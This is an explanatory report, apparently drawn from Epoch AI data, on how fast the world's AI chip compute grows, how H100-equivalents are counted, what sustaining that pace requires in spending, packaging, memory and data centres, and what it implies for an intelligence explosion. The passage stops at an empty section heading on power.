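# The growth of global AI compute and what it implies for an intelligence explosion

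## What does it mean for AI compute to grow two to three times a year?

AI compute is the computing power that companies and researchers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres. In recent years the total computing power of the world's stock of these chips has grown about two to three times a year. That rate affects the industry's costs and electricity use. It also bears on whether AI progress would speed up dramatically if AI systems learned to do AI research themselves, which forecasters call an intelligence explosion, and whether that would require ever more chips. People use "AI compute" for at least five different quantities, which grow at different speeds.

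### Chips, operations and H100-equivalents

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The leading examples are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks chips, data centres and AI models. Such a chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven.

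Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP measure the amount of computation, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures its speed. A chip's speed depends on the precision of the numbers it processes. Halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles the chip's throughput, and common formats in AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or even 4. Comparing the speeds of two chips therefore means little unless both are measured at the same precision.

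The usual convention counts 8-bit operations and compares chips with Nvidia's H100, because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, converts chips to H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Older chips count for less. The database converts 147,645 of Nvidia's A100s, the flagship before the H100, into 46,554 H100e, or about 0.32 each (own arithmetic).

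Without this weighting, chip counts can be a very poor measure of compute. Epoch AI estimates that in the first quarter of 2024, Google received about 416,000 of its small TPU v5e chips, while AMD sold about 34,000 of its large MI300X chips. Google's total was twelve times as many chips but only 1.8 times as much compute, at 83,000 H100e against 46,000 (own arithmetic).

Epoch AI calls H100e an imperfect proxy because it is based on specifications on paper. The peak figure assumes that a chip's arithmetic units never wait, but in practice they often wait for data from memory or from neighbouring chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) describes an index, built by Jason Li of Epoch AI, that takes memory and communication between chips into account when measuring inference (the running of a trained model). In November 2026, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6×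 in one year* applied the index to chip sales. It found that the world's capacity for agentic work, in which a model works through a long task in many steps, had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for peak 8-bit capacity.

*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the period as the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026 and the 90% range for the inference figure as 4.2 to 5.1. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each request has a context of 262,000 tokens (word fragments) already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones. On that workload, one GB300, a recent Blackwell chip, can serve as many requests as eight H200s, the H100's successor with more memory, though its advantage in peak arithmetic is much smaller.

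A fleet of automated AI researchers would presumably be a workload of this kind, so H100e may have understated the growth of 2025–26 for that purpose. There are two reasons to treat the 4.6 with caution. First, the index is a model, and when Epoch AI checked it by running the language model Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered only about half the predicted throughput. The growth rate still holds if older chips fall short by the same proportion, but it is lower if they fall short by less. Second, the jump came largely from one change of chip generation. The next change, from the GB300 to Nvidia's VR200, brings a gain of about 2.2 times per chip on the same index, instead of eight.

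### Five quantities

Figures for 2025, mostly from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), show how far apart the five quantities lie.

| Quantity | What it counts | Size |
|---|---|---|
| New compute | Capacity of the chips sold in a quarter or year | About 13 million H100e in 2025 (own arithmetic: the stock tripled to 20 million) |
| Compute stock | Capacity of all AI chips in existence, switched on or not | About 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 |
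| Operating compute | The part of the stock at work in data centres | 12–16 million H100e at the end of 2025 |
| One company's compute | Capacity that a company uses, whether it owns or rents the chips | OpenAI: about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 |
| Training compute of one model | Total operations in the making of that model | xAI's Grok 4: about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Operating compute is smaller than the stock because chips need racks, power and cooling before they can run. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and of only weeks by the end of that year. If the delay for the whole industry was one quarter, the chips operating at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. If it was two quarters, the total was 12 million.

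A company's compute is easy to miscount because the companies that own chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, but about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, whose users include outside customers. Adding the chips OpenAI uses to the chips Microsoft owns counts some of them twice. Epoch AI keeps separate databases for owners and users. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes the users database as covering the compute that developers use for research, training and inference.

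Training compute is an amount of work, whereas the other four quantities are capacities. As a rough conversion, if chips achieve 30% of the H100's rated peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second during training, 100,000 H100e would take a little over three months to perform the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. The whole stock of 20 million would take under twelve hours if it could all be connected (own arithmetic). The largest training runs therefore use a tiny part of the world's compute, and training compute can outgrow the stock for years by taking a larger share of it or by running for longer. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* shows that training compute has been growing faster, at 5 times a year for leading language models since 2020, against 2.5 times a year for new compute since 2024. Applying the fivefold figure to the world's chips confuses the first row of the table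 with the last.

### Doubling times

Sources state growth either as a yearly factor or as a doubling time. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, then after T months it has grown by g^(T/12). Setting this equal to 2 and solving gives

T = 12 × ln 2 / ln g,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table also shows what each rate amounts to over five years, assuming that it holds throughout (own arithmetic).

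| Growth per year (g) | Doubling time in months | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.0 | 32 times |
| 2.25 | 10.3 | 58 times |
| 2.5 | 9.1 | 98 times |
| 3 | 7.6 | 243 times |
| 3.3 | 7.0 | 391 times |
| 4 | 6.0 | 1,024 times |
| 5 | 5.2 | 3,125 times |

From the same starting point, tripling every year for five years yields almost eight times as much compute as doubling every year.

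### How the stock follows sales

New compute and the stock need not grow at the same rate, though in the long run they converge. Suppose that chip makers sell F H100e this year, that their yearly sales have grown by a factor g every year for a long time, and that no chip ever retires. They sold F/g last year, F/g² the year before, and so on. The stock S is the sum of all these sales:

S = F × (1 + 1/g + 1/g² + …) = F / (1 − 1/g).

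If sales grow 2.5 times a year (g = 2.5), the stock is 1/(1 − 1/2.5) = 1.67 times the latest year's sales. Those sales are therefore 60% of the stock, so most of the world's AI compute is less than a year old. Every term in the sum was 2.5 times smaller a year earlier, so the stock also grows 2.5 times a year (own arithmetic).

The assumption about retirement makes little difference. Epoch AI does not explicitly model retirement either, and in its notes on method it estimates that an Nvidia AI chip typically lasts probably three to six years. If every chip were scrapped after four years, the stock in the example would be 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, smaller. If every chip were scrapped after three years, it would be 6.4% smaller. In both cases the stock would still grow 2.5 times a year (own arithmetic).

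"For a long time" is the weaker assumption. Sales of new compute grew about sixfold in 2023, before settling near the present rate, and a stock that has recently been through such a surge takes a while to slow down. In 2025, on Epoch AI's estimates, new compute grew 2.7 times while the stock tripled. If the stock grew by a factor G last year and sales now grow by a factor g, the stock will grow this year by

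1 + g × (1 − 1/G).

If G starts at 3 and sales then grow 2.5 times a year, the stock grows 2.67 times in the first year, 2.56 in the second and 2.52 in the third (own arithmetic). This is one reason Epoch AI's two growth figures are consistent, with total capacity growing about 3.3 times a year since 2022 and new compute 2.5 times a year since 2024. Another is that the figures cover different periods.

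If chip sales stopped growing, growth in the stock of AI compute would slow gradually. A stock that had been growing 2.5 times a year would still grow by 60% in the first year of level sales and by 37.5% in the second (own arithmetic).

### From compute to an intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the classic argument for an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed even the cleverest humans at every intellectual activity could design better machines. The resulting explosion would leave human intelligence far behind.

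*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that machines able to design better machines need not cause an intelligence explosion. Each improvement may make the next one harder to find, or some other input may run short. Whether an explosion follows depends on how large these effects are, and we need a few more terms to discuss that.

Algorithmic efficiency doubles when a developer needs half as much training compute to reach the same capability. Cunningham and colleagues offer a simple measure of it, the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year (own arithmetic). They warn that a fuller account would look at what models can do and whether the gains depend on the scale of training. Effective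 compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a developer uses five times as much training compute as the year before, with algorithms 2.5 times as efficient, it has 12.5 times the effective compute (own arithmetic).

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers with little or no human labour. This could happen later than AI systems become able to do the work. Cunningham and colleagues use "R&D automatability" for the point at which AI can make improvements at least as good as those human researchers could make at the same cost, and note that companies might keep employing people after that because of regulation or slow adoption.

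Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger condition. It requires AI progress to keep speeding up even though human labour and compute stay fixed, so progress that speeds up because a company has bought more chips does not qualify.

Writers use "intelligence explosion" in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which can happen in equations but not in a physical system. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) used it for a chain of events in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. A burst of progress that multiplied capabilities enormously and then faded would meet the second definition but not the first. Here the term means very rapid growth in AI capabilities driven by AI improving AI, except where a particular model defines it differently, because this looser sense is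 more useful for asking what might happen in the world.

Good's argument, as he states it, leaves out hardware, but compute enters the model of Cunningham and colleagues in three places. Training compute, together with algorithmic efficiency, determines how capable an AI model is. Inference compute runs the trained model, so it limits how many automated researchers can work at once and how fast they think. Experimental compute is used by researchers, human or automated, to test whether their ideas work. A developer has to divide its chips among all three uses. With a fixed supply, running more automated researchers leaves fewer chips for testing their ideas, but if the supply grows 2.5 times a year, all three uses can grow at that rate together. The growth rate of compute therefore affects both how soon AI can automate research and what happens afterwards, though how strongly is disputed.

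Two to three times a year is a default rate, meaning the growth expected if AI systems don't greatly speed up the building of chip factories, power plants and data centres, and if governments or companies don't deliberately halt it. The default includes ordinary commerce, such as AI companies spending their rising revenue on more chips. It also includes an ordinary slowdown if money or electricity runs short.

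## How fast is the world's AI compute growing?

The best current estimate, from Epoch AI, is that new compute has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI has also published rates of 2.3, 3 and 3.3 times a year. All four can be correct because they differ in what they measure, whose chips they include and when they start.

| Growth per year | What grew | Whose chips | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
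| 2.3 times | Stock | Nvidia only | 2019 to 2024 |
| 2.5 times | New compute | All the makers Epoch AI tracks | 2024 to mid-2026 |
| 3 times | Stock | All the makers Epoch AI tracks | 2025 |
| 3.3 times | New compute | Nvidia and Google at first, other makers from 2024 | 2022 to 2025 |

In January 2026, Epoch AI presented 3.3 times a year as the growth rate of total capacity, but it fitted the trend to quarterly sales, so the figure is the growth rate of new compute. The 90% interval is 2.7 to 4.1 times a year. The trend includes 2023, when new compute grew about sixfold as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. A trend that starts in 2024 excludes most of that surge.

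Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, and part of that growth was a delayed effect of the same boom. Epoch AI's Nvidia series starts in 2019, well before the boom, and ends before Blackwell chips enter the count. The 2.5 figure is the most useful of the four for a forecast that starts from today, because it is the most recent and does not depend on 2023, which was an exceptional year.

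### From revenue to chips

Chip companies rarely disclose how many chips they have sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how Epoch infers the numbers from company accounts, remarks to investors, press reports and analysts' estimates.

Nvidia publishes the best data, reporting its data-centre revenue each quarter and separating computing products from networking equipment. Epoch AI takes the computing revenue, which was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, and removes 1–5% for software and cloud services. It divides the rest among chip models, mostly using Nvidia's statements to investors, such as that Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the last quarter of that year. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price to estimate the number of chips, and converts that number to H100e.

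For example, Epoch AI's estimates imply that the B300, the later version of Blackwell, brought in about $23.3 billion in the third quarter of 2025 at $43,000 a chip, or 541,000 chips. Each has about 2.53 times the H100's peak speed, so together they add 1.37 million H100e (own arithmetic). The price is the least certain of these numbers, with a plausible range of $38,000 to $49,000. The same revenue would mean 13% more chips at the bottom of that range and 12% fewer at the top (own arithmetic).

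In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and the equivalent of 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, respectively. Converted to H100e, the model's total is about 7% below Huang's (own arithmetic), which is close for an estimate based on guessed prices.

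Google designs its TPUs but buys them from Broadcom, so Epoch AI bases its TPU estimates on Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was about $20 billion in 2025, and roughly 65% of it came from custom processors, mostly for Google. Epoch AI estimates what each TPU costs to make from the prices of its parts, then adds Broadcom's profit. At a gross margin of 60%, for instance, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch AI puts the TPUv7's price at $12,000, while outside estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000. At $8,000, the same spending would buy 50% more chips (own arithmetic). Epoch AI's estimate of the split between TPU models relies heavily on conversations with experts.

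The evidence is thinner for the remaining makers. AMD disclosed more than $5 billion in AI chip revenue for 2024, but it usually reports this revenue together with server processor revenue, so Epoch AI has to guess the split. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines outside analysts' estimates. It also tracks Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, whose roughly 110,000 main AI chips in 2025 equal about 29,000 H100e (own arithmetic).

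Such estimates can be far off for one of the smaller chipmakers without changing the global total much. Epoch AI first used satellite images of data centres and analysts' reports to estimate that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but Amazon disclosed in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million. The error was about 0.7 million H100e, or 4% of the world's stock (own arithmetic).

### Where the estimates are weak

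Most of Epoch AI's estimates for a single chip and quarter have a 90% interval that extends a factor of about 1.5 above and below the middle value. These errors affect the estimated growth rate only if their proportional size changes over time. If every price were 20% too high in every quarter, for example, the estimated stock would be wrong but its growth rate would be right.

One such error comes from counting more companies from 2024, when the figures for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin, which adds to the apparent growth at that point. Epoch AI thinks the effect is minimal because it estimates that these companies accounted for less than 10% of production at the time. In its own table, however, they account for 25% of the H100e sold in the first quarter of 2024 (own calculation from the late-January 2026 data, which still contained the inflated Trainium2 figure).

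Counting all chip makers, rather than only Nvidia and Google, raises the estimated growth rate slightly. Epoch AI estimates growth by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of quarterly sales. For the fourteen quarters from Q2 2022 to Q3 2025, this method gives growth of 3.9 times a year for all makers and 3.6 times for Nvidia and Google alone (own arithmetic).

Both results are higher than the published 3.3, possibly because an unfinished final quarter pulled the published rate down. The table contains partial figures for the first quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2025, and including them lowers the all-maker result to 3.4. With or without these figures, the results lie within Epoch AI's interval, and neither problem affects the newer rate of 2.5.

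There was certainly a surge in 2023, but the sixfold figure is less reliable because it starts from the small and poorly documented sales of late 2022. In Epoch AI's older series for Nvidia, quarterly additions rose less than fourfold over the same year (own arithmetic). The two series agree fairly well on the number of Hopper chips but not on the number of A100s, the previous generation.

Estimates vary most for Chinese chips. Epoch AI reports that for 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected 653,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, the broker Bernstein 350,000 and Bloomberg about 300,000. The US Commerce Department put all of Huawei's AI chips at 200,000, perhaps because it counted only those made entirely in China. Epoch AI uses 600,000 for the 910C, and its interval for Huawei's whole output, 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, looks too narrow given that disagreement. The choice of estimate matters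 a lot for China's position but has little effect on global growth, since using Bloomberg's figure would lower the world's new compute in 2025 by only about 2% (own arithmetic).

Epoch AI leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, Intel's Gaudi and the products of start-ups such as Cerebras. It believes these chips make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Leaving them out would distort the growth rate only if their share were changing quickly.

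H100-equivalents are calculated from chips' peak specifications, so they may understate growth in useful capacity, as Li's inference index suggests. Ignoring retired chips makes little difference while sales grow this fast.

The lag between sale and use does not necessarily change the growth rate. If every chip starts running three months after it is sold, operating compute follows the same curve as total compute sold, three months later. Operating compute grows more slowly only while the lag is getting longer, which could happen if chip production grew faster than the supply of buildings and power.

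### The size of the stock

Adding up the quarterly estimates gives the following totals. The first three rows are this report's calculations from Epoch AI's January 2026 table, and the last uses Epoch AI's later estimate of about 20 million H100e.

| Year | New compute (million H100e) | Total sold since the start of 2022 (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 6.9 |
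| 2025 | About 13 | About 20 |

The early totals are too low because they omit every chip sold before 2022. Epoch AI's older series implies that about 0.4 million H100e of Nvidia chips existed at the start of that year, if it counts 16-bit operations, as its Hopper figures suggest. With these chips included, the stock grew 2.8 times in 2023 rather than 5.6 times (own arithmetic), though they make little difference by 2025. The stock therefore never grew sixfold in a year, although sales may have.

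Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, put the stock at more than 15 million H100e. The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, around twice the average power consumption of New York City. Newer sales can largely explain the later, higher figure of 20 million. Nvidia's accounts at the time ran only to October 2025, and Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of chip sales by maker, implies sales of about 4.5 million H100e in the final quarter alone (own arithmetic).

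The stock has since passed 30 million H100e. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists 2.6-fold growth in peak capacity over the year to mid-2026. The quarterly table puts the whole stock at about 12.6 million H100e in mid-2025, so if that growth applies to all of it, the stock was about 33 million a year later. Starting instead from 20 million and letting quarterly sales grow from 4.5 million at 2.5 times a year also gives 33 million for mid-2026, and about 53 million for the end of the year (own arithmetic).

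Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips.

### The record before the boom

Another way to measure growth is to look at individual machines. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues (2025) compiled data from 2019 to 2025 on over 500 AI supercomputers, which are large clusters of chips that work together. The performance of the leading systems grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. According to Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, a newsletter summary of the study, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, and faster chips accounted for the rest of the growth.

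The newsletter describes this as an Epoch AI study, so it is a check by a different method but not by an unrelated organisation. It measures the largest machines, not the world total, and the two could grow at different speeds. The paper also acknowledges that AI supercomputers are hard to define, that theoretical performance can be a poor guide to their usefulness for large training runs, and that Chinese owners may have become more secretive.

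Still, the agreement with the chip data is encouraging. The stock of Nvidia computing power grew by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7 each year from 2019 to 2022 (our calculation from Epoch AI's quarterly series). So growth since 2024 has been close to its pace before ChatGPT, and 2023 looks like the exception.

The study's figures are now out of date. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. The record was then held by a Google site with the equivalent of 80,000 H100 chips, and Epoch AI now puts the largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million. The biggest sites have recently grown faster than the world's total compute, which reflects how a few companies concentrate their chips more than how many chips the world produces.

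### Is growth slowing?

Growth in new compute has clearly slowed since 2023. Epoch AI finds some evidence that it has continued to slow since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia has recently begun shipping Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, but its accounts up to July 2026 include no Rubin sales.

The next table compares each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, which makes the pattern easier to see. It covers only Nvidia and Google, to avoid the break in coverage in 2024. The figures are our own calculations from Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, with Voronoi's figures for the last quarter of 2025.

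| Quarter | New compute from Nvidia and Google, compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Q4 2023 | 5.9 times |
| Q1 2024 | 5.9 times |
| Q2 2024 | 3.4 times |
| Q3 2024 | 2.6 times |
| Q4 2024 | 2.9 times |
| Q1 2025 | 3.1 times |
| Q2 2025 | 3.1 times |
| Q3 2025 | 3.1 times |
| Q4 2025 | 2.6 times |

Once the H100 boom was no longer in the comparison period, growth ranged from 2.6 to 3.1 times with no steady decline. The low point of 2024 came in the last quarter before Blackwell sales began, and growth then recovered. This fits a lull between chip generations, although growth that quarter was also measured against very strong sales in late 2023. Computing power per dollar rises in similar steps. Epoch AI found that it barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell.

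Shipments of Google's TPUs also nearly stopped growing in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled from the second quarter to the third, reaching 2 million H100e. That puts the second quarter at about 1 million, barely more than the 976,000 in Voronoi's chart for the last quarter of 2025. The third-quarter total was still 2.5 times that of a year earlier, matching the global trend (own arithmetic).

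The lack of statistical significance is only weak evidence that growth hasn't changed, because there are so few quarters of data. From early 2024 to late 2025, sales scattered around their trend by about 7%. With that much scatter, comparing the first five of ten quarters with the last five could only just distinguish growth of 2.8 times a year from growth of 2.2 times, at the 10% significance level (own arithmetic). Over five years, the faster rate would multiply new compute by 172 and the slower rate by 52.

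A modest slowdown could therefore be under way without showing up in the statistics. For now, the dip before Blackwell and the jump in TPU shipments make a temporary lull the more likely explanation. The first few quarters of Rubin sales should be a better test. If growth stays well below 2.5 times a year with a new generation of chips on sale, it will be hard to attribute that to a lull.

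## What has to be built each year to keep this pace?

If new compute keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, the world will have to add 2.5 times as much in 2026 as it did in 2025, and more than six times as much in 2027. For buyers, that growth rate is the increase in spending multiplied by the increase in computing power per dollar. For chip makers, it is the increase in the number of chips multiplied by the increase in computing power per chip.

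### Spending and performance per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that the average performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, after inflation (90% interval 1.36 to 1.66). Spending grew by a factor of 1.7 a year from the start of 2024 to the end of 2025 (own arithmetic, from a straight line fitted to the logarithms of Epoch's quarterly figures). Multiplying the two gives the observed growth in compute, a factor of about 2.5 a year.

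The match is partly a coincidence, because the two periods differ and the two factors have alternated in importance, as the yearly totals from the same data show (calculated for this report, except for performance per dollar).

| Year | Spending on AI chips (2025 dollars) | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in new compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1 times | 1.23 times | 3.8 times |
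| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6 times | 1.91 times | 3.1 times |

In 2024, companies mostly bought more of the same chips. In 2025, the switch to Blackwell contributed more than the extra money did.

Growth in 2025 is 3.1 times in the price data but 2.7 times in Epoch AI's count of H100e. The price data give a higher figure because Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the format, which gives a chip credit for its 4-bit speed. One GB300 is then worth about 3.8 H100s, against 2.53 when only 8-bit operations count. Recounting the GB300 at 2.53 lowers growth in 2025 to 2.7 times and the trend in performance per dollar from 1.49 to about 1.4 times a year (own arithmetic). Spending would then have to grow 1.8 times a year to sustain compute growth of 2.5 times a year.

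The gain per dollar looks smaller still over a longer period. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that from 2019 to 2025 the performance of the leading machines grew 2.5x a year and their hardware cost grew 1.9x a year, so performance per dollar grew about 1.3x a year. If performance per dollar returned to that growth rate and spending kept growing 1.7x a year, new compute would grow only 2.2x a year. To keep new compute growing 2.5x a year, buyers would have to increase spending 1.9x a year. Starting from $196 billion in 2025, they would spend about $725 billion on chips in 2027, instead of about $570 billion with the recent gains (own arithmetic).

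Performance per dollar can also rise without technical progress. Epoch AI prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's high margin, but prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average chip bought in late 2025 (own arithmetic), so a shift in spending from Nvidia to such chips would raise the average.

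### Wafers, packaging and memory

Forecasters can also estimate compute growth from chip production. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) did this for AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. Dean expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and chip production to grow 1.65-fold, so total compute would grow about 2.25-fold a year.

He defines efficiency as computing power per unit of chip area, so a larger chip counts as more production, not a better design. He expected Nvidia's Rubin chip to do six times as many 16-bit operations per second as the H100 on about 2.4 times the area. Efficiency would therefore grow by a factor of 2.5 over three years, or 1.36 a year, in line with the historical trend he was extending.

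Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes three parts that AI chip production depends on. The first is the logic die, which does the calculations. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes these dies on round slices of silicon called wafers. The second is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds a model's data and supplies it to the logic die fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM by stacking ordinary memory chips. The third is advanced packaging. In TSMC's version, called CoWoS, the logic die and the memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon with much denser wiring than a conventional package allows. According to Epoch AI, TSMC makes the logic die roughly 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before, so a shortage affects sales some months later.

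Dean thought wafer supply would not limit AI chip production before 2028. AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023, and those lines sometimes ran at only 70% of capacity. He calculated that even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40% of that capacity by 2027.

Packaging and memory were different, because AI chips already used most of the supply. Capacity for each had grown about 2.5 times in 2024, but TSMC planned to expand packaging capacity 1.6 times a year, and SK Hynix projected about the same growth in demand for memory. Dean guessed that both industries would exceed those figures and double their capacity each year. He divided that by 1.2, because newer chips are harder to package and need taller memory stacks, and got annual growth of about 1.65 times.

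Epoch AI's estimates support the diagnosis: in 2025, the four largest American chip designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12% of its advanced logic. That 12% matches annual doubling from 3% in 2023. Packaging was the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory became the tightest as TSMC expanded its packaging capacity. US export controls had just cut off Chinese buyers of HBM, but American demand more than replaced theirs, partly because Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, twice as much as the H200. Epoch AI finds that memory's share of component costs rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025.

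Dean's deduction for difficulty looks like the weak step. By the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, TSMC's packaging capacity rose from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025. Average capacity in 2025 was therefore about 2.1 times that of 2024. Multiplying this by 1.35 for efficiency, with no deduction for difficulty, gives 2.8, close to the actual growth in new compute of 2.7 times (own arithmetic).

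### How the forecast has done

| End of year | Dean's forecast or estimate (million H100e) | From Epoch AI's figures (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | About 2 |
| 2024 | 8.5 | About 7 |
| 2025 | 18 | About 20 |
| 2026 | 40 | About 53 if sales stay on trend |
| 2027 | 100 | About 135 if sales stay on trend |

The forecast for 2025 was only 10% too low because two errors mostly cancelled out. Dean started from a higher stock than Epoch AI's figures imply, but expected it to grow 2.1 times in the year, when it grew nearly three times.

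Dean's forecast of 40 million H100e for 2026 now looks cautious. The stock was about 33 million in the middle of the year, and if sales followed the trend after that, it passed 40 million around September. His forecast of 100 million for the end of 2027 looks cautious too. If the stock starts 2027 at 53 million, reaching 100 million would take sales of 47 million H100e that year, only 1.4 times those of 2026 (own arithmetic).

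The two columns use slightly different definitions of H100e. Dean converts chips to H100e by multiplying operations by bits, which Epoch AI does in its price data but not in its H100e figures. He also leaves out chips with less than about a quarter of the H100's performance. On a strict reading of Dean's definition, the B300s sold in 2025 would add about 2 million H100e to Epoch AI's total and make his forecast look worse (own arithmetic). I wouldn't put much weight on this adjustment, because his own examples use 16-bit operations.

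### From an empty site to running chips

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 2.1 years to build, measured from when satellite images or permits show that builders have begun clearing land to when the whole site can draw one gigawatt. Developers have to find a site and negotiate its power supply before then, so the full process takes longer.

Developers get power in different ways. At one of OpenAI's planned Stargate sites, the utility DTE Energy will supply all the electricity, and Epoch AI reports that the project is paying for a battery system to support it. SpaceXAI was in more of a hurry at Colossus 2 in Memphis and installed its own gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Most of the next table comes from that page's dated construction record. The November figures are from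 Epoch AI's newer count, with the cost scaled up from the June figure (own arithmetic). IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling.

| Date | Stage | Compute (H100e) | IT power | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Land clearing begins | 0 | 0 | |
| October 2025 | First 110,000 GB200 chips running | 278,000 | 239 MW | $9.1 billion |
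| April 2026 | 110,000 GB300 chips added | 556,000 | 490 MW | $18.6 billion |
| June 2026 | At least 220,000 more GB300s | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |
| November 2026 | Largest known site | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | About $47 billion |
| Early 2027 (projected) | Third building complete | 1,824,000 | 1,531 MW | $58.0 billion |

The first chips at Colossus 2 were running less than eight months after land clearing began, partly because one building already stood on the site. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. Assuming a typical allowance for cooling, Colossus 2 passed one gigawatt of total power between April and June 2026, 13 to 16 months after clearing began (own arithmetic). SpaceXAI, then called xAI, had projected 12 months.

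Chips make up only about half of the cost. The second cluster cost $9.5 billion, of which $4.7 billion went on 110,000 GB300s at about $43,000 each (own arithmetic). The rest went on servers, networking, buildings, cooling and power equipment. Colossus 2 cost about $32,000 per H100e, whereas Dean had expected an industry average of $20,000 in 2026. His average includes Google's cheaper chips, but the gap suggests that the build-out, which has delivered more compute than he expected, has also needed more money.

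These costs are less certain than they look. Colossus 2, the Abilene site in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and Meta's unfinished Hyperion each work out to almost exactly $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power (own arithmetic). Three companies are unlikely to have paid the same price to within 1%, so the match probably comes from Epoch AI's cost model.

Meta's Hyperion, in rural Louisiana, shows what the next round of sites will look like. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projected that the site would have 4.1 million H100e by early 2028, using 1,632 MW of IT power and costing $61.8 billion. Epoch AI has since lowered its compute projection to 3.7 million H100e, still two and a half times what Colossus 2 has now. Meta plans to keep building after that. The Next Web's *Meta’s $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana* reports a projected cost of more than $200 billion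 for the campus and ten gas-fired power plants totaling over 7 gigawatts.

If chip sales stay on trend, customers will buy about 33 million H100e in 2026, enough to fill 22 sites the size of Colossus 2 today. In 2027 they would need room for about 82 million, or 56 such sites (own arithmetic).

### Why power grows more slowly than compute

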